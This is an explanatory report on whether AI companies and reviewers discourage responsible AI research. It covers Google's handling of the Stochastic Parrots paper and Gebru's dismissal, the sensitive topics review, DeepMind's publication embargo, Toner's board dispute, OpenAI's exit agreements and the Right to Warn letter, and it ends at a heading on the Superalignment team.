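# Is responsible AI work discouraged? The evidence on pressure from employers and reviewers

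## What responsible AI work is, and what discouraging it would mean

Responsible AI work is research or practice meant to find, measure or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. It includes work on fairness, ethics, privacy and safety. Some of it is published, such as measurements of how often a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) repeats private data. Much of it appears only in companies' internal test reports.

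Many people who do this work are employed by the companies whose products they examine, and some say those companies hinder their work. The companies usually answer that they apply ordinary rules. For example, when Google rejected a paper on language models in 2020, its AI chief, Jeff Dean, said it "didn't meet our bar for publication", while Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the paper and co-led Google's AI ethics team, called the review opaque and irregular, as Fortune (2020) reported.

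Discouragement is broader than censorship. In *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) define scientific censorship as action aimed at keeping particular ideas from an audience for reasons other than low quality. Discouragement covers anything an employer, reviewer or funder does that makes responsible AI work harder, slower, less rewarded or riskier to do or publish, whatever the motive. For example, a budget cut that leaves a fairness team with two people discourages the work without censoring it.

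### Who does the work

Industry researchers who publish are the most visible group. Dean said in December 2020 that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on developing AI responsibly in the past year, among more than 1,000 projects.

The work of product staff is harder to see from outside. They test systems for bias, document how a model was built and judge whether a feature is safe to launch. At Meta, risk assessors had to approve updates before they reached users, until a change reported by WYSU (2025), an American public radio station. This work initially depended on individual enthusiasts, according to *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), but many companies now assign it formally. Staff who are assigned the work do not always have a say in decisions. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, lists "power to act" among four common barriers.

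AI developers also keep safety teams, which look for dangerous abilities and behaviour in new models. The employer decides where these teams sit in the company. In 2024 Google moved responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. Google's *Building for our AI future* explained that the move would bring them closer to where models are built. In August 2026 DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would move from DeepMind to the part of the company that handles public policy.

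Academics don't work for AI companies, but they often need the companies' money, data or access to their models. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or deter the testing that would expose flaws, and that developers have told some researchers to redact findings.

People who do responsible AI work belong to two research communities that don't collaborate much. Fairness and ethics researchers mostly study harm that deployed systems already cause, such as biased or opaque decisions and effects on workers and the environment. Catastrophic risk researchers study whether people could lose control of very capable systems, or whether such systems might deceive their makers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword and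 found 2,959 purely on ethics, 2,874 purely on safety and only 609 that mixed the two. In their network of authors, 83% of collaborations were within one community. The separation is partly due to disagreement. Some ethics researchers argue that speculation about extinction draws talent and money away from helping people whom AI harms today, and some engineers reply that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model.

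Research on catastrophic risk and work on fairness both belong to the question because both can produce findings that an AI company would prefer not to hear, and both often pass through the same managers and reviewers. Looking at only one field would also give the wrong picture of a company that funds research on catastrophic risk generously but underfunds its fairness staff, or the reverse. Such a company is not hostile to responsible AI work as such.

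### How a paper gets out of a company

Suppose a team suspects that its employer's chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in dialect. A manager has to grant the time, computing power and data to study this, so the project can end before anyone drafts a paper. At some companies, the topic itself also needs clearance. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal, reports that Google added a sensitive topics review that year. It required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects on a list. The list included bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China, religion and dozens of other subjects.

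Once the team has a draft, it goes to internal publication review, which staff must pass before they send a paper outside the company. Reviewers can approve the draft, ask for changes, delay it or refuse it. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) write in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that scientists in the technology industry generally need this approval and have also signed extensive non-disclosure agreements. NIST, the US government's standards laboratory, also has an internal review, in which five people typically read a manuscript before release: the group leader, two technical reviewers, the division chief and a member of an editorial board.

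The team then submits the paper to a conference, where much AI research first appears. A large conference usually takes submissions once a year, so an approval that arrives a week after the deadline can delay the paper by months, even though nobody refused it.

In peer review, other researchers judge a paper submitted to a conference or journal. The reviewers are volunteers whom organisers typically choose for experience and expertise, as VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) explains. They can recommend rejection or demand changes. A conference may add an ethics review, which separately checks whether the paper's methods or likely uses raise ethical problems. It may also ask for a broader impact statement, in which authors describe the possible social effects of their research. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required these statements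 in 2020. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, saw the requirement as a sign of growing interest in responsible publication.

After a paper is accepted, staff still have to prepare the final version, and their employer can ask for more changes or tell them to withdraw the paper.

A company reviews an academic's paper only if a co-author works there or a contract provides for a review. A product tester's finding goes instead to whoever runs the product, who may fix the fault, ask for another test or launch anyway, and outsiders would have no way of knowing which.

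Pay and promotion decisions follow a slower cycle. At a large technology company, managers typically rate each employee once or twice a year against agreed goals, senior staff compare the ratings across teams, and the results affect bonuses, shares and promotion. The choice of goals therefore matters a great deal, and prevented harms are harder to count than launched products. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, found that some employers had added good documentation of how models perform to practitioners' performance targets.

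### Six forms of discouragement

An employer, reviewer or funder can discourage responsible AI work by any of the following:

- Blocking or delaying it. Google DeepMind holds "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release, according to a Financial Times report that Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reposted.
- Rewording it. A senior Google manager told the authors of a study on recommendation software to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and added that this did not mean hiding real challenges.
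- Under-resourcing it. Staff who test for bias often have to fit the work into timetables and budgets that product teams control, as Deng and colleagues report.
- Rewarding other work. Practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described workplaces that put speed, scale and measurable performance ahead of ethical reflection.
- Punishing the person. After Melvin Reuber had done research on pesticides and cancer, his boss issued a severe reprimand and a chemical industry magazine printed most of it, a case that comes from Martin (1998), in *Advice for dissident scholars*.
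- Bringing about self-censorship, where researchers drop a topic or soften a sentence before anybody objects.

Self-censorship is the hardest of these to document, because it leaves no rejected draft. It often results from a chilling effect, in which people hold back work or speech because they have seen others suffer for it. The best measurement of something similar comes from outside AI. In 2003, members of the US Congress attacked government grants for research on sexual behaviour, and a list covering the grants of 157 scientists reached the National Institutes of Health, which had awarded them. The agency defended every grant and withdrew none. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed the scientists three years later. Of the 82 who answered, 51% said they had since removed "red flag" words from their grant applications, 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them, and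 four had changed jobs or moved abroad.

Only about half of the scientists replied to the survey, and the most worried may have been the most likely to reply. The scientists surveyed were also the targets of the attack, so colleagues who only watched may well have reacted less. But many respondents changed what they did even though none of them had lost a grant because of the controversy.

### What else could explain it

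Most of the actions on that list also have innocent explanations, and each explanation leads one to expect something slightly different.

If reviewers are enforcing quality, they should send back weak papers with flattering results as readily as weak papers with embarrassing ones. But quality is partly a judgement call. Nearly every paper has flaws, as Clark and colleagues point out, so a reviewer who dislikes a conclusion can usually find a real fault to cite, and may not notice that the conclusion was why they objected. Likewise, an author whose paper deserved rejection may sincerely believe it was suppressed.

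If a company restricts publication to protect trade secrets, the restrictions should affect any research that would help a competitor, whether or not it concerns harm. DeepMind's embargo broadly seems to fit this pattern. One researcher there could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" today. That Google work introduced the design behind modern language models, and it was about performance rather than harm.

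Security is a reason to withhold details that an attacker could use. Biologists have faced this problem for longer than AI researchers. According to the Partnership on AI, the journal Nature considered redacting parts of a 2012 paper on how bird flu might spread between mammals. A company concerned about security would withhold such details but would not normally object to researchers saying that a weakness exists.

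Legal caution is a harder case. In 2020 Google researchers showed that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. A draft of their paper described how this could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. Insurance Journal reported that the researchers removed the discussion of legal risks after company reviews, and Google published the paper. A company lawyer would probably cut such passages from any paper. But they appear mainly in papers about harm, so a rule applied evenly will still affect responsible AI work more.

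Pressure on researchers can also come from an ordinary preference for products. Meta reportedly wanted scientists at FAIR, its fundamental research laboratory, to spend more effort on products and less on publishing, according to heise online's *FAIR*. Meta replied that it had not prevented researchers from publishing. If a push towards products were the only pressure at a company, a group working on new learning methods should lose about as much as a group working on bias.

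### The test of unequal treatment

Two comparisons help separate discouragement aimed at responsible AI work from these other causes. The first is whether employers and reviewers treat responsible AI work worse than comparable work. The second is whether they treat unwelcome findings worse than welcome ones. Treating unwelcome findings more strictly than welcome ones of equal quality and confidentiality is selective suppression.

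Martin, who has studied attacks on dissenting scholars since 1979, calls this the double standard test. If a university refuses a researcher promotion for publishing too little, the test is whether it also refused colleagues with the same publication record.

A company can fund responsible AI work well but restrict what gets published, or the reverse. It might run a large safety laboratory and suppress the results it dislikes, or publish every harm its staff discover but employ too few people to discover many.

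An experiment is the cleanest way to make the comparison. Stephen Ceci and colleagues tested ethics boards with research proposals that differed only in whose treatment the study would examine. Clark and colleagues report that the boards were more likely to reject a study of discrimination against white men than an otherwise identical one about women and minorities, and that they justified this with respectable objections, such as small samples, that they applied inconsistently. Outsiders can't run such an experiment on a company's internal review. They see one decision on one paper, not what the company would have decided if the same methods had produced the opposite result. Martin thinks that final proof of suppression never exists, and that a double standard together with a pattern across many cases is about the strongest evidence available.

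Equal treatment can also do damage. A six-month embargo on all papers about generative AI delays any that warn of a danger, and that delay can harm the people at risk.

Five kinds of evidence bear on the two questions. Documented cases come with dates, letters and usually two accounts, but only some disputes become public. Written rules, contracts and laws establish what a company is allowed to do to its staff, which can be very different from what it does. Interviews and surveys reach people who never had a public dispute, though those with a grievance may be more willing to talk. Counts of papers and funding show trends over several years, but not the papers that people were afraid to write. Conference review records come closer to a like-for-like comparison because reviewers' scores can be compared with the decisions, but for company authors they cover only papers that the employer had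 already allowed them to submit.

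## Cases at Google: paper reviews, dismissals and delayed publication

Google's disputes with its researchers are unusually well documented. Staff leaked emails and internal webpages, gave interviews under their own names and, in one case, sued the company. Much of the evidence concerns a single paper, which Google told its authors to withdraw in November 2020.

### The Ethical AI team and its earlier papers

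The paper came from the Ethical AI team, about a dozen people in Google Brain, then the company's most prominent AI laboratory. Margaret Mitchell, an expert in software that describes images in words, formed the team in late 2017. Timnit Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018.

Google had been nervous about this kind of research for some time. Simonite (2021) recounts in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that the company's first paper on fairness in machine learning came out in 2016, after months of internal debate over whether to discuss discrimination by software in public. Mitchell's first paper at Google was about detecting smiles equally well across races and genders. She chose smiles partly for their pleasant associations, but still had to attend rounds of meetings with lawyers. Google seemed less hesitant about more conventional AI projects. Comparing the two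 kinds of work is the right way to judge unequal treatment, but the comparison here is based on an impression rather than a count.

In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020), Gebru also said that conversations with public relations and policy staff had "watered down" earlier results. Dean pointed out that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors.

The team did change some products. It helped persuade Google to limit a face recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any use. It also introduced model cards, short documents that set out when an AI system works well and when it fails, and Google's cloud division adopted them. (Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one.) But product teams often had no engineers to spare for safeguards,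 so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself.

### What the paper argued

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* began in September 2020, when Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of the new language models. Bender hadn't, so they wrote the paper together, with a graduate student, Mitchell and three other members of Mitchell's team. The parrot in the title stands for a program that imitates language statistically without understanding it. The paper surveys earlier studies and includes no experiments of its own.

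MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* summarised the draft under four risks:

- Energy and cost. The authors cited estimates by Emma Strubell and colleagues that training BERT, the language model behind Google's search engine, produced 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide. That is nearly as much as a return flight between New York and San Francisco. One far more intensive training method would produce 626,155 pounds. Rich organisations get most of the benefit, the authors argued, while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest.
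- Unexamined data. Text from the internet contains racist and sexist language, and under-represents people with little internet access. The datasets are too large for anybody to check properly.
- Misdirected research. Companies can make money from models that manipulate language well, so less effort goes into models that might understand it, or that need less data and energy.
- Illusions of meaning. People readily trust fluent text. In 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and the police arrested him.

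Simonite reports that Mitchell expected readers to find the paper boring, and that an academic who saw the submitted version called it "middle of the road". But the paper mentioned BERT more than a dozen times, and BERT was already part of Google's main product. It also discussed GPT-3, the largest language model of the time, from the rival developer OpenAI.

### From approval to dismissal

The dates below come from Gebru's emails and interviews, Simonite's reconstruction and press accounts of a letter by Google staff.

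- September 2020: Forty Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two other responsible AI teams attended, but nobody had invited the Ethical AI team.
- October: Gebru told Dean about the draft. He replied that it wasn't his area but that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She had also told the communications department.
- 7 October: The authors submitted the paper for internal publication review and received approval the next day, according to Vice. VentureBeat, describing the same staff letter, dates the first approval to September and names Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, as one of the two approvers. The authors then sent the paper to a conference.
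- 19 November: Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. She told her to retract the paper by 27 November or take the Google authors' names off it.
- 26 November: Bengio read Gebru a list of objections. Kacholia had told him not to send her the document.
- 27 November: Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page reply and asked how the authors might revise the paper.
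- 30 November: Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.
- 1 December: Gebru sent Kacholia her conditions for staying at Google. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain and their allies, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices".
- 2 December: Kacholia rejected the conditions and ended Gebru's employment.
- 3 December: Dean emailed Google Research with the company's account.
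- 7 December: Google Walkout for Real Change, a group of employees who had organised a protest in 2018, published a rebuttal.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduced Gebru's message to the mailing list and Dean's email to staff, so readers can check much of the dispute themselves.

Dean complained that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although "we require two weeks for this sort of review". He was right about the short notice, if the staff's own dates are correct. But the staff also checked internal records and found that most approvals came just before a deadline and that 41% came after it. If those findings are right, Google didn't enforce its timetable very strictly for other authors. Dean's email also confirms that somebody approved the paper before the authors submitted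 it, though he presented the approval as premature. The authors therefore didn't bypass internal review, and Google reversed its own approval.

Dean also complained that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". His examples were newer work on making models more efficient and recent work on reducing their bias. MIT Technology Review found that the draft had 128 references and mentioned several attempts to shrink models, reduce the computing power they need and measure their bias. The draft argued that these attempts were not enough. "Ignored" is therefore too strong, though Dean may well have been right that particular papers were missing. Those would have been easy to add, and the authors had more than a month before the final version was due.

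Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, wrote that Google's reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". This is one person's experience, but it suggests that Google held this paper to a standard it didn't usually apply. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and its authors presented it in 2021. Bender's page of press coverage lists a 2022 Bloomberg story about a later Google paper that cited *Stochastic Parrots*.

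Both sides were partly right about the feedback. Dean wrote that the authors had received feedback explaining the decision. The staff replied that managers had provided nothing in writing and no chance to revise. Bengio had read a confidential document to Gebru, who wasn't allowed to know who wrote it. By her recollection and notes, its writers requested no specific edits. They complained that the paper treated topics "casually" and was too bleak, and claimed that Google had "engineered" its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. Google later said managers had been guarded because they feared Gebru would spread the feedback within the company.

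These objections differ somewhat from the ones Dean gave in public, because a missing reference is a fault in scholarship, while bleakness mostly concerns the paper's conclusions. The offer to let the paper go ahead without Google names also suggests a concern beyond scholarship, since removing names does not fix a weak literature review. Dean, however, wrote that the gaps "prevented us from being comfortable putting Google affiliation on it", according to SBS's *Google researcher Timnit Gebru wrote a staff email about ‘marginalised voices’*. A company can reasonably care about what appears under its name, but then it is protecting its reputation as well as its standards.

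Accounts differ on whether Gebru resigned. In her email to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process. Otherwise, she would leave after she had time to prepare her team. *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers* (Kahn, 2020) relays much the same account, which she gave to Bloomberg. Mitchell, who had received a copy of the email, objected that Gebru "didn't even mention resignation", The Next Web reported. Gebru may not have used that word, but she did say she would leave if Google didn't meet her conditions.

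Dean called Gebru's departure a resignation that Google had accepted. But Gebru had offered to leave later under certain conditions, and Google ended her job at once without accepting her terms. Kacholia's reply said, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." Vice cites a California rule that treats workers as fired if they give a future leaving date and the employer dismisses them immediately. It is less clear whether the rule applies here, because Gebru had proposed to negotiate the date.

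Google's motive is the hardest thing to establish. In her reply, Kacholia also cited Gebru's message to the mailing list and called parts of it "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru had told colleagues there that documents about diversity changed nothing, and that they should stop writing them and think about how outsiders could put pressure on the company. Many employers would object to a manager writing that. Before then, Gebru had repeatedly challenged senior staff over the treatment of women and Black employees, and one Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm". Other employees suspected a turf war with responsible AI teams closer to the products, or thought that resistance grew as research came nearer to search and advertising. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she didn't think the outcome was only about the paper.

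The case is therefore better evidence that Google blocked a critical paper on unusual grounds than that it dismissed Gebru for writing one. Her dismissal is hard to separate from the blocked paper, though, because she wrote the message Google objected to in response to the order to withdraw the paper.

### Mitchell's dismissal and the new rules

By mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal. Some outside academics refused to review Google's papers, and the conference that had accepted *Stochastic Parrots* dropped the company as a sponsor. The rest of the Ethical AI team wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, on 16 December. They asked for an apology from Dean and Kacholia, a more senior job for Gebru if she wanted to return, and a public commitment to academic integrity. They wrote that their research had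 to be able to contest the company's "short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas" (Fortune, 2020).

Mitchell believed that sexism and racism had contributed to Gebru's departure. She wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory, according to Simonite's sources inside Google. On 20 January 2021 Google announced that it had suspended her and that she had set off an internal security system. Google fired her on 19 February, citing "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies, including removing confidential business documents. Her lawyers' press release presented the dismissal as a response to her "raising concerns of race and gender equity at Google".

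The two versions may describe the same act. A security team would investigate anyone who ran a script to pull files out of a corporate account. It would help to know how Google treated other employees who copied internal material but weren't in a public dispute, and neither side has said. Without that comparison, Mitchell's case is weaker evidence than Gebru's. It also concerns her complaints about discrimination more than any paper. Even so, Google had lost both leaders of its most independent ethics team within three months.

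Bengio, their manager, resigned in April (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021) and went to Apple. David Baker, a director with 16 years at the company, also quit over Gebru's treatment. Google put its responsible AI teams under Marian Croak, an engineering executive who had earlier shown interest in *Stochastic Parrots*. The company said it had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and would expand that work. Dean told staff he was sorry that the company had not handled the matter "with more sensitivity".

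At an internal meeting in February 2021, Maggie Johnson, chief operating officer of Google's research division, promised to make paper approvals smoother and more consistent by the middle of the year, according to a recording obtained by Reuters (*Google reportedly promises change to research team after high-profile firings*, 2021). But a Google source told Simonite that under the new guidance, projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams than before. This probably made refusals less surprising, since researchers would hear objections earlier. It also gave product teams more say over research into their products' faults.

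### The sensitive topics review

Google already reviewed papers internally for pitfalls such as the disclosure of trade secrets. In June 2020, according to three employees, it added the sensitive topics review, which involved extra consultations. Reuters revealed the new review that December in a report carried by Business Recorder as *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020).

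Google explained the rule on an internal webpage, saying that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. The list of subjects also included Iran, Israel, COVID-19, insurance, home security, location data, telecoms, self-driving vehicles and systems that personalise web content. Researchers also had to consult before studying faces or sentiment, or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation.

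On its face, the rule applied to topics regardless of findings, so a flattering paper about self-driving cars would have needed the same consultation as a worrying one. But the list included studying Google's own services for bias, which is almost by definition responsible AI work, and many of the other entries, such as faces, race and location data, are subjects that fairness and privacy researchers spend much of their time on. The rule would rarely have applied to research on faster ways to train neural networks.

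Google officials also stepped in at later stages. Reuters found that they asked researchers on at least three papers not to portray Google's technology negatively.

| Subject of the paper | Before the changes | As published |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation systems, like the one that picks videos on YouTube | "Concerns" about disinformation, unfair results, too little variety and political polarisation; a mention of YouTube | Such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content"; no references to Google products |
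| Understanding a foreign language | A more direct reference to mistakes by Google Translate | The authors used Google Translate; a separate sentence explains that they had to "review and fix inaccurate translations" |
| Personal data and copyrighted text that language models reproduce | A discussion of possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law | The finding itself, without the legal risks |

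The evidence isn't equally good for all three papers. Reuters had seen a draft of the recommendation paper and heard the internal correspondence about it. It relied on one source for the translation paper and on a person familiar with the matter for the third. It also quoted phrases rather than whole passages, so the published recommendation paper may discuss harms elsewhere.

With that caveat, the recommendation paper comes closest to selective suppression. After a manager asked for a positive tone, a list of risks became a list of benefits. The same manager had told the authors not to hide real challenges, so the final wording may partly reflect researchers' guesses about what would be approved. The information remained in the translation paper, but readers have to combine two sentences to learn that Google's product was making mistakes.

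The third case is more favourable to Google, because the company let its researchers publish a paper on an embarrassing discovery about a technology it was building into its products. But the researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails first, and that experience may lead an author to choose an easier subject next time. The same paper probably prompted a long internal complaint by Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, about changes that company lawyers had made to work on language models. According to Simonite, Carlini likened the lawyers' role to "Big Brother stepping in" and wrote that the changes played down the problems and removed references to Google's own technology.

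Those removals are more telling than the legal cuts, because taking out the product's name leaves the general finding intact but makes it harder to connect with the company responsible. Yet Google had openly promoted its use of BERT in 2019, when Dean and two vice presidents invited journalists to its headquarters to hear how the model improved search.

Four staff researchers told Reuters that they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of potential harm. Mitchell, then still at Google, said that if researchers working within their expertise could not publish for reasons unrelated to good peer review, "then we're getting into a serious problem of censorship".

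Google declined to comment on the Reuters story. Dean had said earlier that month that the company supported AI ethics scholarship and was improving its reviews, because too many checks "can become cumbersome". His count of more than 200 responsible AI papers in a year makes it unlikely that Google was trying to stop such research altogether. But the figure covers only published papers, including those that reviewers softened, and doesn't show how many examined Google's own products. Even a large number of papers on fairness methods would not rule out the possibility that the company blocked research that embarrassed it.

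Nor is it clear that this review was what stopped *Stochastic Parrots*. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through it.

### Satrajit Chatterjee and the chip-design paper

A later dismissal involved research on chip design rather than ethics. Satrajit Chatterjee was a senior engineering manager whose duties included evaluating a Google project that used AI to design the layout of computer chips. He challenged a paper Google had published praising the method. The company fired him in March 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023).

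Chatterjee sued that May. In his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), he called Google's claims about the method fraudulent and alleged that the company had punished him for whistleblowing. He also pointed out that Dean had founded and overseen the project. Google asked the court to throw out the whistleblower and wrongful termination claims, and in July 2023 a California judge tentatively refused.

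The complaint gives only Chatterjee's side. The judge refused to dismiss it because the claims, as alleged, were serious enough to go further, but did not decide whether the chip paper was wrong or why Google fired Chatterjee.

Chatterjee's criticism concerned the performance of a design tool and had no bearing on race, privacy or the environment. If his account is right, Google would have punished criticism of a prized project whether or not it concerned harm, and the Gebru case should be read in that light. Ethics researchers would still suffer more from this practice, because criticising prized projects is a large part of their job.

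### Limits on publishing since 2023

The arrival of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in November 2022 gave Google another reason to restrict papers, this one commercial. Executives declared a "Code Red" that December to focus the company on AI. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that Dean announced limits on publication at a quarterly meeting early in 2023. One employee who attended summed up the mood as "OpenAI was beating us at our own game". People working on language models had already noticed a change. A former researcher described repeated, intense reviews with senior staff before a paper could go out. Some scientists left because of the restrictions.

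In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Two years later the Financial Times reported that the combined laboratory had tightened its publication rules again. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The best-known rule was a six-month embargo, meant to stop rivals such as OpenAI from profiting from DeepMind's most valuable work, according to Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

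An embargo of that kind affects capability research at least as much as research into harm. A commercial motive explains two other allegations less well. Researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A poor result for Gemini, Google's family of language models, would give a rival few ideas worth copying, though it might help the rival sell its own models. If DeepMind published favorable results and withheld unfavorable ones from research of equal quality, that would clearly be selective suppression.

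The OpenAI case is harder to explain, because a company that cared only about its own image should have been glad to publish the work. DeepMind's managers may have feared that OpenAI would retaliate in kind, or they may have wanted to give OpenAI time to fix the flaws before attackers learned of them, which is normal practice in computer security. The effect on the researcher is much the same either way, but only the fear of retaliation would count as avoiding unwelcome findings.

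DeepMind told the Financial Times that its updated policies would preserve its teams' ability to publish and contribute to wider research. None of the scientists claimed that publishing had stopped, so this statement is compatible with almost everything they alleged. The press accounts are based on what seven people, some of whom had left the company, remembered or had heard. They include nothing like the drafts and emails from 2020.

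Tech Brew's *Google's AI godfathers are logging off* reports that Dean left Google in August 2026 to start a company, and that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stepped back from his role the same day. A plan to move DeepMind's responsibility team also became public that month. The move would put the team alongside the policy staff whom researchers had to consult under the 2020 rules.

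## Cases at OpenAI: exit agreements, disputed research and dismissals

Google's best-known dispute was about a paper, but staff and managers at OpenAI have argued at least as often about contracts, computing power and contact with outsiders. OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, then added a for-profit arm in 2019 and gave staff a financial stake in it. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work better than people) benefits all of humanity. Many safety researchers joined because of that mission and judged the company by it when they left, a stricter standard than most employers face.

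### Helen Toner's paper

In October 2023 Helen Toner and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions* through a research centre at Georgetown University, where she worked. She was also one of six directors on OpenAI's board. The paper is about costly signals, which are promises or actions that others can believe because whoever makes them would lose something by going back on them. *Decoding Intentions* credits OpenAI with publishing a frank account of the risks of GPT-4, then its newest model, but says that the launch of ChatGPT had pushed rivals to cut corners. It describes Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, as having shown more restraint by delaying its own chatbot.

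Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained about the paper in an email to colleagues seen by The New York Times. He wrote that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to the company because a US regulator was investigating OpenAI's use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he added. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis. Senior staff later discussed whether to remove her from the board, according to the newspaper.

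The board dismissed Altman that November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he returned within days, and Toner gave up her seat. She said in a May 2024 podcast that after the paper came out, Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that a law firm's review had found that worries about safety or the pace of development did not cause Altman's dismissal. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer Toner's allegation about Altman's attempt to remove her.

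The email is good evidence that OpenAI's chief executive objected to a paper because of the damage it might do, whether or not it was accurate. It is weaker evidence about how the company treats its staff, because Toner was a director, and most companies would expect a director to raise criticism privately first. OpenAI also had no power over her job at Georgetown, and the paper remained available.

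### The exit agreements

The threat to departing employees is much better documented. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them ever to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from disclosing that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

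That stake could be worth millions of dollars for long-serving staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. He believed at the time that he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman answered the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He wrote that the provision should never have been in the company's documents, that he was embarrassed, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published some of the documents, including incorporation papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company power to cancel vested equity. Departing employees sometimes had only a week to sign, and when one asked for more time, a company representative warned that not signing could affect their equity. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from its share sales, which were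 almost the only way to turn their equity into cash.

Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity. It removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them.

Nobody disputes that the clause existed or that OpenAI never enforced the penalty, but it is unclear what Altman knew. He approved the incorporation papers by signing them, though a busy executive may well sign such papers without reading every provision. Other senior managers had signed the letters that explained the threat to departing employees, so at least some of the company's leaders knew about it.

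The threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. It is unknown how many stayed silent for this reason. OpenAI gave the same papers to departing employees in general, so it did not single out those doing responsible AI work. But the threat mattered most to people who left because of something they thought the public should hear, and safety researchers were more likely than most to be in that position.

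### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know far more than the public about the abilities and risks of their systems, have strong financial reasons not to share this knowledge, and use confidentiality agreements that stop staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves.

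They asked companies to accept four principles:

- Make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding money people have earned.
- Set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
- Let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

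The last principle goes much further than the others because it would let an employee decide that internal channels had failed and then disclose something the company considered secret. A company could reasonably worry that staff would judge this wrongly, or that competitors would benefit from the disclosure. The signatories answered that they would not need such an exception if a trustworthy channel existed.

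OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline for staff. The letter gives no example of a specific danger that a company had hidden, so it is best read as evidence of what insiders feared. Six of the thirteen signatories signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

### Computing power for the Superalignment team

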